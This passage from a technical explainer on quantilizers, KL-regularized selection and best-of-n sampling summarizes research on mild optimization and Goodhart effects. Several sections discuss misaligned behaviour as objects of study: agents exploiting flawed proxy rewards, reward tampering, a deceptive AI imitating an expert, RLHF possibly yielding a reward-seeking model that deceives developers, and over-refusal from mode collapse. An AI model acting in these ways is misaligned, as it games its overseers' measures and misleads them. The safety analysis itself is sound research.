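The system also receives human demonstrations, which follow a distribution $D$. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the average of $I$ over them is at least $-k$. On this view, teachers may leave a requirement out of their instructions as long as they show it in their behaviour. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best worst case, and the answer depends on the possible range of $I$.

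| Assumption about the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above $c$ | Quantilize | $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}c$ |
| Never below $-c$ | Maximize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | $\max U - c$, or $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |
| No limit either way | Imitate | $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |

Taylor's setting is the first row with $c = 0$, where unwritten considerations can only make an action worse. In the trading example $k$ is \$100, so a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees \$4,460 minus \$1,000, the \$3,460 found earlier. The best $q$ depends on how quickly utility rises towards the top of the ranking. If utility is nearly flat, imitation is best, because selection multiplies the possible loss and adds almost no utility.

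In the second row, even the worst hidden loss is tolerable. A maximizer can lose at most $c$ from it, and stopping partway between imitation and maximization never improves the guarantee.

The third row is the most damaging to the proposal. Any strategy other than imitation takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can attach a huge hidden loss to the first action and a huge hidden benefit to the second. These cancel out for the demonstrators, keeping their average acceptable, but not for the strategy. For example, traders might phone their clients before a large sale, and the calls might add no recorded profit but occasionally prevent a disaster. Ranking by profit could eliminate the calls, and the cap on increases would not stop this. MIRI acknowledges the related weakness that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when common actions tend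 to have either very high or very low expected utility.

Another commenter told Jermyn that the guarantee vanishes if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. But Taylor's theorem only requires a limit on the average cost under the base distribution, so a single action can have an arbitrarily high cost if the base distribution takes it rarely enough. The average is hard to check, though. An action that occurs once in a million draws and costs a billion dollars adds \$1,000 to the average, and it will almost certainly not appear in a sample of a few thousand.

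*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead corrects the reward. It subtracts a penalty that grows with how atypical a candidate looks, so that the adjusted score is a cautious estimate of true quality. If its measure of atypicality is good, this method can distinguish a suspicious answer from a sound one of the same rank. A quantilizer can't do this, but Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers doesn't require a measure of atypicality.

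### A task that needs only mild selection

In their 2016 research agenda, Taylor and co-authors say the main problem is finding a distribution from which a random draw is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. Such distributions exist for easy tasks, but a plain imitator might be enough for those.

Jermyn argues that power and danger rise together. A single sample from a model of good people is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, so it is unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples favours outputs that the model rarely writes, which might include the work of an exceptional biologist on their best day or of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. Prompting for extreme ability has the same drawback, even with one sample.

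Strong selection also takes a lot of computation. Sampling about $1/q$ times gives $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, so ten bits take about a thousand samples and twenty bits about a million. Jermyn concludes that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation. A commenter replied that developers might train a second model on the selected outputs, to avoid repeating the sampling on every use.

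A more abstract argument compares quantilizers with maximizers that can choose only among short strategies. Suppose the base distribution generates plans as random bits, so that an n-bit plan has a probability of about $2^{-n}$. If $q = 2^{-n}$, everything the quantilizer might pick is at least as good as the best n-bit plan, because that plan alone would fill the top fraction. Conversely, a list of roughly $2^n$ pseudo-random plans will probably include one from the top fraction, and a maximizer can specify its position in about n bits. The two are therefore about equally effective, to within a fixed number of bits. A task that needs $q = 2^{-100}$ requires something like a maximizer choosing freely among all 100-bit programs, which few people would consider mild optimization.

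How worrying this is depends on the base distribution. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25, built on a good imitation of them, would succeed every time if its ranking were accurate. This quantilizer is also equivalent to a limited maximizer, but one that applies two bits of selection to human attempts. The equivalence is a concern mainly when samples from the base distribution would almost never succeed at the task without selection.

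High-scoring options also have to be plentiful enough that those with accurate scores outnumber the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, when some of the observed rewards are false. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and five of them have a true reward of 0 while the rest are accurate, the average true reward is still at least 0.855. But states in which the agent tampers with its own reward signal may well have higher observed rewards than any accurate state. Raising the threshold could then leave only corrupt states. The paper finds that the strength of its bounds depends heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

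### Many decisions in a row

The cap applies to one decision. If a system quantilizes m decisions separately, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to $(1/q)^m$.

In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats the games separately names two numbers above 0.875, which limits it to 1/64 of all pairs. If the hidden cost falls entirely on those pairs, its expected cost is 64 times that of the base distribution. A quantilizer that treats both games as one decision samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so its expected cost is eight times that of the base distribution.

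The same arithmetic applies to language models. Choosing the best of four complete answers could make a given answer at most four times as likely as it would be without selection, while choosing the best of four continuations at each of ten steps could make it about a million times as likely.

Compounding does no harm if the total hidden cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision, because each term then rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. It becomes dangerous when the cost depends on the combination of decisions. Suppose a system buys or sells one share every minute, with even odds in the base distribution, and another computer records the choices as bits and runs them as a program after a million minutes. Each choice at most doubles in probability, yet the full sequence could encode any program, including a malicious one. A system that quantilized each trade for profit would be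 very unlikely to write such a program, but the example shows that assuming additive costs is not harmless.

Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal control" (2018), one of the proposals indexed in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, makes a weaker assumption about sequences. The system moves through a finite set of states with known rules, and the hidden penalties attach to states and add up over time. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later times counting for less, and let $\sigma$ be the trusted policy. The quantilal policy maximizes

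$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta\, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ reflects how large the penalties might be. One limit thus covers the whole process: the system pays for its largest increase in time spent in any state. With a constant discount rate, a policy that looks only at the current state is sufficient, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, as with ordinary optimization. The policy may have to act at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. The stock-trading program would still escape the penalty unless the description of a state included the record of past trades.

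### The 2019 experiment

Taylor and co-authors had suggested testing mild optimization in games with exploitable glitches. Carey ran a test of this kind on three tasks. For each task, he trained a maximizer by reinforcement learning on a flawed proxy reward and an imitator to copy recorded human play. He trained the quantilizers to copy only the top fraction of those recordings, ranked by the proxy.

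| Task | Human recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Minus one point per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

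Carey plots quantilizers with q of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, each averaged over five training runs, though the methods description gives a narrower range of 0.125 to 0.5. On all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer.

Imitation was a harder baseline to beat. In Hopper the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so the claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is too strong for those two.

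The results also don't match the theory. Quantilization did best in Hopper, but only pinball has a guarantee, because its implicit reward can never rise above zero. Carey points out that the theorems assume access to the exact distribution, whereas the experiment had a finite set of recordings and networks that copied them imperfectly. The samples were small, with the top 1% amounting to about 38 recordings for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for pinball.

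Another advantage of Hopper was that human players who leaned forward more also tended to move well, so the recordings with the most lean were better than average by the true reward. The reinforcement learner could lean in ways that no human player had, and it fell over.

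## KL-regularized selection as a Bayesian update

A quantilizer puts a hard limit on how much more likely any one answer can become. Developers who train a model on human feedback usually charge for distance instead. For a single prompt, they look for the distribution $\rho$ over answers that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution $\pi$:

$$J(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \pi).$$

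The KL-regularized objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 2 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2.

### The tilted distribution

The best distribution has an exact formula. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\rho/\pi)$, so both parts of the objective fit inside one average:

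$$J(\rho) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\left[\log \frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The product $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z_\beta$, gives a probability distribution called the tilted distribution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\rho) = \beta \log Z_\beta - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

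Only the final KL term depends on $\rho$. It is zero when $\rho$ equals $\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for rewards that are bounded above, so $Z_\beta$ is finite.

If the base model is equally likely to write either of two replies and one has a reward one point higher, the tilted distribution makes that reply 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, 7.4 times at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the base model's distribution almost unchanged. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the replies with the highest reward.

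Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, but tilting also uses the size of the gaps between them. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so shrinking the reward scale weakens tilting.

### The base model as prior, the reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the tilted distribution has this form. The base model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

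To make this literal, they assume that rewards are never above zero and introduce a yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" for text $y$ with probability $e^{r(y)}$. The reward might be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, for example. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of texts given a "yes" is then

$$P(y \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{P(\text{yes})},$$

which is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$. If two equally common drafts have a 90% and a 45% chance of being inoffensive, the posterior favours the safer draft by two to one. At $\beta = 0.5$ it favours that draft by four to one, as if two independent reviewers had each approved the text.

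The comparison explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that a better reward would not prevent it, since nobody would want a model that writes only one text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

It also separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. The target is then the base distribution with every cursing reply removed and all other replies in their original proportions. A developer can sample from this target by discarding replies that contain curses, or train a new model to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues treat a poorly chosen target and a poor approximation as different failures.

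In ordinary inference, the facts determine how strong the evidence is, but here the developer sets its strength by choosing $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments.

### How the odds of a side property change

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels $Z_\beta$:

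$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y')} = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}\; e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is one, so the two answers keep their prior proportions at every $\beta$. Summing over all the answers with and without a side property gives its odds:

$$\text{final odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{with}]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{without}]}.$$

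The last factor has the same role as the pass-rate ratio. In the online shop, 70% of drafts were warm, and the accuracy check passed 40% of warm drafts and 60% of curt ones. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the warm share changes as follows.

| $\beta$ | Ratio of average exponentiated rewards | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 63% |
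| 0.1 | 0.67 | 61% |

Lowering $\beta$ further has almost no effect. Dymetman proves that, as $\beta$ goes to zero with pass-or-fail rewards, the tilted distribution approaches the base model restricted to passing answers. The shop's 61% is the same share rejection sampling gave.

With graded rewards, the warm share can rise or fall depending on $\beta$. Suppose every warm draft scores 1, while 99% of curt drafts score 0 and the other 1% score 10. The average reward is then 1 for warm drafts and 0.1 for curt ones. At $\beta = 10$ the warm share rises slightly, from 70% to 72%, but at $\beta = 1$ it falls to 3%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare curt drafts that score 10. If those high scores are mistakes, the KL penalty does little to limit their effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization fails to mitigate errors in heavy-tailed rewards.

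If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, selection can change any property's odds by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This limit is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, so bounding the reward prevents large shifts in the odds only if $\beta$ is not too small.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but it also moves the distribution. An answer at rank $u$ gets the weight $nu^{n-1}$, so if every answer has its own rank, the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that weight under the new distribution:

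$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

But a language model's answers are discrete, so each one covers a range of ranks and gets the average weight over that range. Averaging unequal weights lowers the KL divergence, so the formula is only an upper bound.

In the coin example from Beirami and colleagues, the exact KL divergence is $\log 2$ minus the entropy of a coin that lands tails with probability $2^{-n}$. At n = 10 this is 0.685 nats, close to its limit of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100.

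Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. But for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", which has a few very likely answers, the formula is loose by the time n reaches about 20.

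The true KL divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. In one example, the highest-scoring of five answers has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. KL levels off once n is large enough for the samples to reliably include the best of the four common answers, then rises again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare answer starts to appear.

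### Win rate and soft best-of-n

Win rate is the chance that a selected answer scores higher than one drawn from the same model without selection, with ties counting half. If ties never occur, best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n selects from $n$ of them.

A win rate is the average rank of the selected answer, so maximizing it at a given KL divergence is the problem solved above, with rank in place of reward. Gui and colleagues use this to show that the optimal weight for rank $u$ is proportional to $e^{cu}$, where a larger $c$ means stronger selection.

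Best-of-n's weight, $nu^{n-1}$, does almost as well as the optimum. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum wins about 67.6% at the same KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Thresholds, like quantilizers, do slightly worse by this measure, but Beirami and colleagues note that they raise the reward more for a given amount of computation.

Best-of-n is near-optimal here with respect to the selector's ranking, whether or not that ranking reflects true quality. Win rate counts a narrow win and a huge one equally. If the size of the reward matters, the best distribution is the tilted one, and best-of-n can be far from it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, in which best-of-n falls well short of the best trade-off between average reward and KL until n reaches about 50.

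The paper's remedy is to make the final choice random. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their chances of being selected are 63%, 9%, 23% and 5%. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as $\lambda$ grows, it becomes a random pick, which is the same as sampling from the base model.

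For a fixed $\lambda$, the results approach the tilted distribution with $\beta = \lambda$ as $n$ grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining gap satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \text{soft best-of-}n) \le \frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, ten draws bring the gap below 0.03 nats. At $\lambda = 0.1$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws. The bound is a worst case, but strong tilting does need many draws, because soft best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn.

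### Equal KL, unequal protection

Two selection rules with the same KL divergence can treat a rare property very differently. The cheapest way to raise a property from a base rate $p$ to a new rate $t$ is to multiply the probability of every answer that has it by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. The cost is

$$t \log \frac{t}{p} + (1-t) \log \frac{1-t}{1-p}.$$

Raising a property's frequency from 1% to 50% of answers requires a KL divergence of at least 1.61 nats from the base model. Best-of-13 selection produces about the same divergence, 1.64 nats, if the reward ranks every answer differently. But it can raise the property's frequency to at most 12%, because there is an 88% chance that none of the thirteen candidates has the property.

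| Base rate | New rate | Minimum KL | Best-of-n at about the same KL | Highest rate that best-of-n allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 nats | n = 13 | 12% |
| 1% | 90% | 3.82 nats | n = 123 | 71% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 6.21 nats | n = 1,359 | 0.14% |

The tilted distribution makes this targeted shift if the reward adds a fixed bonus to answers with the property and is otherwise the same for all answers. Going from 1% to 50% requires a bonus of $\beta \log 99$, or about $4.6\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that overrates the property by 0.46 points is enough. Best-of-n would spread its 1.6 nats across the whole ranking, and its limit on any single answer would hold however large the bonus was. A developer worried about rare behaviour therefore learns little from a KL figure without knowing which selection rule produced it.

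Gui and colleagues make a similar point about common properties. They note that policies with the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. In their experiments, response length varied widely without a matching change in the estimated KL.

A small KL budget can allow a lasting change of behaviour in long conversations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base model. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and the researchers capped its total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

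With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

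Averaging KL per token would hide this. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend considering the total KL.

The researchers trace the problem to the prior. A model that imitates people must assign some probability to behaviour it has not ruled out, especially simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. The researchers doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so an agent that stayed close to the base model was probably much further from the people the model imitated.

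The proposed replacement is a pessimistic imitator, which uses several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. In theory this rules out actions the person would never take, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

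### Trained models and the ideal posterior

Best-of-n samples exactly from its own distribution because it does not change the model's weights. Training changes the weights to approximate the tilted distribution, so the results above apply to the trained model only to the extent that the approximation is good.

Dymetman shows how a poor approximation can change a side property that has no bearing on the reward. In a small example with five possible answers, three pass a check. Among the passing answers, the base model gives the third a 36% share. Suppose training can reach only two distributions:

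| | Chance of passing | Third answer's share of passing answers | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the base model's proportions | 93% | 36% | 0.44 nats |
| Concentrated on the third answer | 98% | 90% | 1.22 nats |

The concentrated distribution's average reward is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence is 0.78 nats larger, so it scores better on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. If the third answer is the only warm one that passes, the warm share of passing answers rises from 36% to 90%, although all three earn the same reward. The ideal posterior would have kept that share at 36%. Lowering $\beta$ brings the ideal posterior closer to a clean filter, but it also makes a limited model more likely to collapse.

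*ARMOR* (2026) found a related asymmetry in experiments that raised $\beta$. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model, which the penalty targets, fell sharply. The reverse divergence, which is large when the trained model has dropped answers that the base model gives, fell much more slowly. A model can thus have a low penalty and still lack many of the base model's ways of reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such collapse to the pursuit of average reward itself, which a KL penalty doesn't remove and can restrain only with careful tuning.

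The software may not optimize the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examined four ways of adding a KL penalty to training, based on two common estimates of the divergence. Both estimates are correct on average, but only one of the four methods gives the correct gradient on average. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses one of the other three. Another method's gradient averages zero, so in expectation it acts like no penalty, and it made some training runs unstable. The correct method produced better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

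A deeper objection is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may turn a language model into an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deceiving its developers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the model remains a predictor after RLHF, but predicts text under an added condition, such as that the text is helpful. If Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice, it supports this hypothesis, because Bayesian updating is a form of conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

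One of their arguments against it is that a good predictor of human text must be able to predict people who plan and pursue goals, and training might turn that ability into planning by the model itself. Training for helpfulness might at first make the model predict a helpful person. Later, the model might lose most of its ability to predict and keep only the planning, which it would use to produce its own output. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, or penalizing KL divergence, could preserve the broader ability to predict.

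Their other argument is about simplicity. A trained model has to store its condition in its weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside, and a detailed condition might take more space than a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. If training tends to find the simplest solution regardless of its starting point, it could favour an agent with such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point matters, because training begins from a model that is already a predictor.

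Mode collapse is some evidence against the ideal picture, because an exact posterior would keep all the equally good answers. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse even innocent requests. Hubinger and colleagues regard mode collapse as a sign that trained models might depart from the posterior in other, more serious ways. They also see an ordinary explanation for it. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people write, while training on approval penalizes it for writing things people would not approve of. A model can avoid the second penalty by giving only a narrow range of safe answers.

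Even if the hypothesis is true, a reward may not single out one condition. High scores for helpfulness are equally consistent with "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful." Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has a specific yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. In Korbak and colleagues' framework, the update then conditions directly on the property people were asked about. The prior still determines whatever the question did not cover.

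## When selection overwhelms the prior

Most selected answers will have a rare property if selection favors it by a factor greater than the base model's odds against it. For a property with a base rate of 1%, those odds are 99 to 1, so half of the selected answers will have it when an answer with the property is 99 times as likely to be selected as one without it. How much selection this takes depends on how rewards are distributed within each group.

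### Three crossovers

Suppose the rewards of answers without the property follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In the first case, the property adds half a standard deviation to the average reward. At a threshold of 3, which about one answer in 700 clears, answers with the property pass 4.6 times as often as the others but make up only about 4% of the answers that pass. The ratio doesn't reach 99 until the threshold is about 9.3, which only one answer in $10^{20}$ clears.

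If the property adds two standard deviations instead, a threshold of 2.9 is enough, and one answer in 270 clears it.

In the third case, the property leaves the average reward unchanged but makes rewards 1.5 times as spread out. Jokes in customer replies might do this, if some score high and others score low. The crossover then comes at a threshold of 3.9, which one answer in 11,000 exceeds.

Best-of-n needs somewhat more candidates than these pass rates suggest, because the best of n draws sometimes falls short of the threshold.

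| Effect of the property on reward | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-1,000 | n at which it reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 4% | about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Mean higher by 2 | 7% | 27% | 65% | about 420 |
| Same mean, 1.5 times the spread | 2% | 5% | 16% | about 16,000 |

Drawing $10^{20}$ answers at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years, so in the first case selection cannot overwhelm the prior in practice.

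The three cases differ so much because of how quickly normal distributions thin out. With a mean advantage of $d$, a reward of exactly $t$ is $e^{dt - d^2/2}$ times as likely for an answer with the property as for one without it. This equals the prior odds against the property, $O$, when

$$t = \frac{\log O}{d} + \frac{d}{2}.$$

Halving a small advantage therefore roughly doubles the reward at which the two groups are level. The number of draws $n$ needed to find a reward of $t$ grows roughly as $e^{t^2/2}$, so doubling $t$ quadruples $\log n$.

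If the spread is larger by a factor of $s$ and the mean is unchanged, the likelihood ratio at $t$ is $\frac{1}{s}e^{(1 - 1/s^2)t^2/2}$. Its exponent also grows with the square of $t$, so the required n is roughly a fixed power of the prior odds. For very rare properties, this makes a larger spread more effective than a higher mean. With a base rate of one in a million, the two-standard-deviation advantage requires an n of about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$, while the larger spread requires about $4 \times 10^{11}$.

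Tests with a small n can entirely miss an effect of reward spread. In the third case, best-of-2 leaves the property's frequency at exactly 1% because each group's rewards are symmetric around the same mean.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* applies similar reasoning to correct and incorrect answers. The best of many normal draws lies near $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. If incorrect answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, their best reward therefore catches up with that of the correct answers at about

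$$n^\star = e^{(D/S)^2/2},$$

where $D$ is the gap between the two mean rewards and $S$ is the gap between the two standard deviations. The formula ignores how common each kind of answer is, and it is rough when n is small.

The paper also gives average means and variances for real reward models. When Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored grade-school mathematics answers, correct answers had a mean of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, and incorrect answers had a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5. With these figures, the formula puts the crossover at about 120 candidates. For a related model that scored harder problems, the two variances are so close that the formula puts the crossover far beyond any possible sample size. These averages hide differences between problems, and real rewards are only roughly normal, so the formula gives a rough scale at best.

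### Graded properties drift slowly

Length, formality and similar properties vary by degree, so the natural measure is how far their average moves. Put both the property $z$ and the reward in standard deviations from their means, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. If the average of $z$ rises in a straight line with reward, answers with reward $r$ have an average property value of $\rho r$. Averaging over the winners of best-of-n then gives

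$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{best of } n] = \rho\, m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, provided that rewards are normal. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, start from the same straight line for true quality, with a slope equal to the covariance of reward and quality divided by the variance of reward.

Suppose the online shop's replies average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with reward.

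| n | Expected maximum, $m_n$ | Shift in length, in standard deviations | Average length of selected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 120 words |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 138 words |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 150 words |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 159 words |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 178 words |

The first ten candidates add 18 words, and going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 19 more. The expected maximum grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and the KL divergence of best-of-n roughly as $\log n$. The shift is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Normally distributed rewards would explain the square-root pattern that earlier experiments found in average reward.

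If length and reward are jointly normal, the base model's variety in length also largely survives. Under best-of-1,000, the standard deviation of length falls only from 40 words to about 38. But a modest change in the average can make extreme lengths much more common. Replies of more than 240 words make up 0.13% of the base model's output and about 1.7% under best-of-1,000.

### Light and heavy tails

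These calculations rely on normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Among draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are also at least five above it. The far end of a distribution is called its tail. A tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that $e^{ax}P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $a$.

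The power law $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \geq 1$ is a simple example of a heavy tail. About half of the draws above 4 are also above 5, and about half of the draws above 40 are also above 50, so among extreme draws, much more extreme ones are not surprising.

The difference matters because a reward is a sum, $r = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the scorer's error. A high reward may come from a good answer, a large positive error, or both.

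Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables and that their sum is 6. An even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a split of 6 and 0, because one very extreme value is far rarer than two fairly extreme ones. Selecting for a high sum therefore selects for some real quality.

Kwa and Thomas contrast this with densities proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, which have heavy tails. A total of 6 is then about 2.8 times as likely to come from a 6 and a 0 as from two 3s, and a total of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from a 100 and a 0 as from two 50s. A very high reward therefore usually comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error. If error has the heavier tail, the share of high rewards that come from error grows as the reward rises.

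### When selection picks noise

Kwa and Thomas proved what happens in the limit when error is independent of quality. They model optimization as keeping only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold $t$. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the tail of true quality is lighter by more than a factor of $t$, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

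The right-hand side is the average quality of an unselected answer, so very strong selection does not improve average quality. To pass a threshold of 1,000, an answer of quality 1 needs an error of 999, and an answer of quality 2 needs an error of 998. When the error distribution has a heavy tail, those two errors are almost equally likely, so passing is almost no evidence of which answer is better. Answers good enough to pass with only a small error are too rare to affect the average much.

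By contrast, if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises average quality without limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where quality does have an upper limit and finds three possible outcomes. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, with quality 1, and the rest are bad, with quality 0. The error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution (an exponential tail on each side) with scale 1, or the power law above.

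| Share of answers that pass | Good answers among them, normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 21% | 25% | 23% | 47% |
| 4.6% | 41% | 23% | 27% |
| One in 1,300 | 75% | 23% | 13% |
| One in a million | 94% | 23% | 10.3% |

With normal error, the share of good answers keeps rising towards 100% as selection gets stronger. With Laplace error, it reaches a plateau, because each extra point of quality always multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor. With power-law error, mild selection works better than it does with the other two, but strong selection brings the share almost back to 10%.

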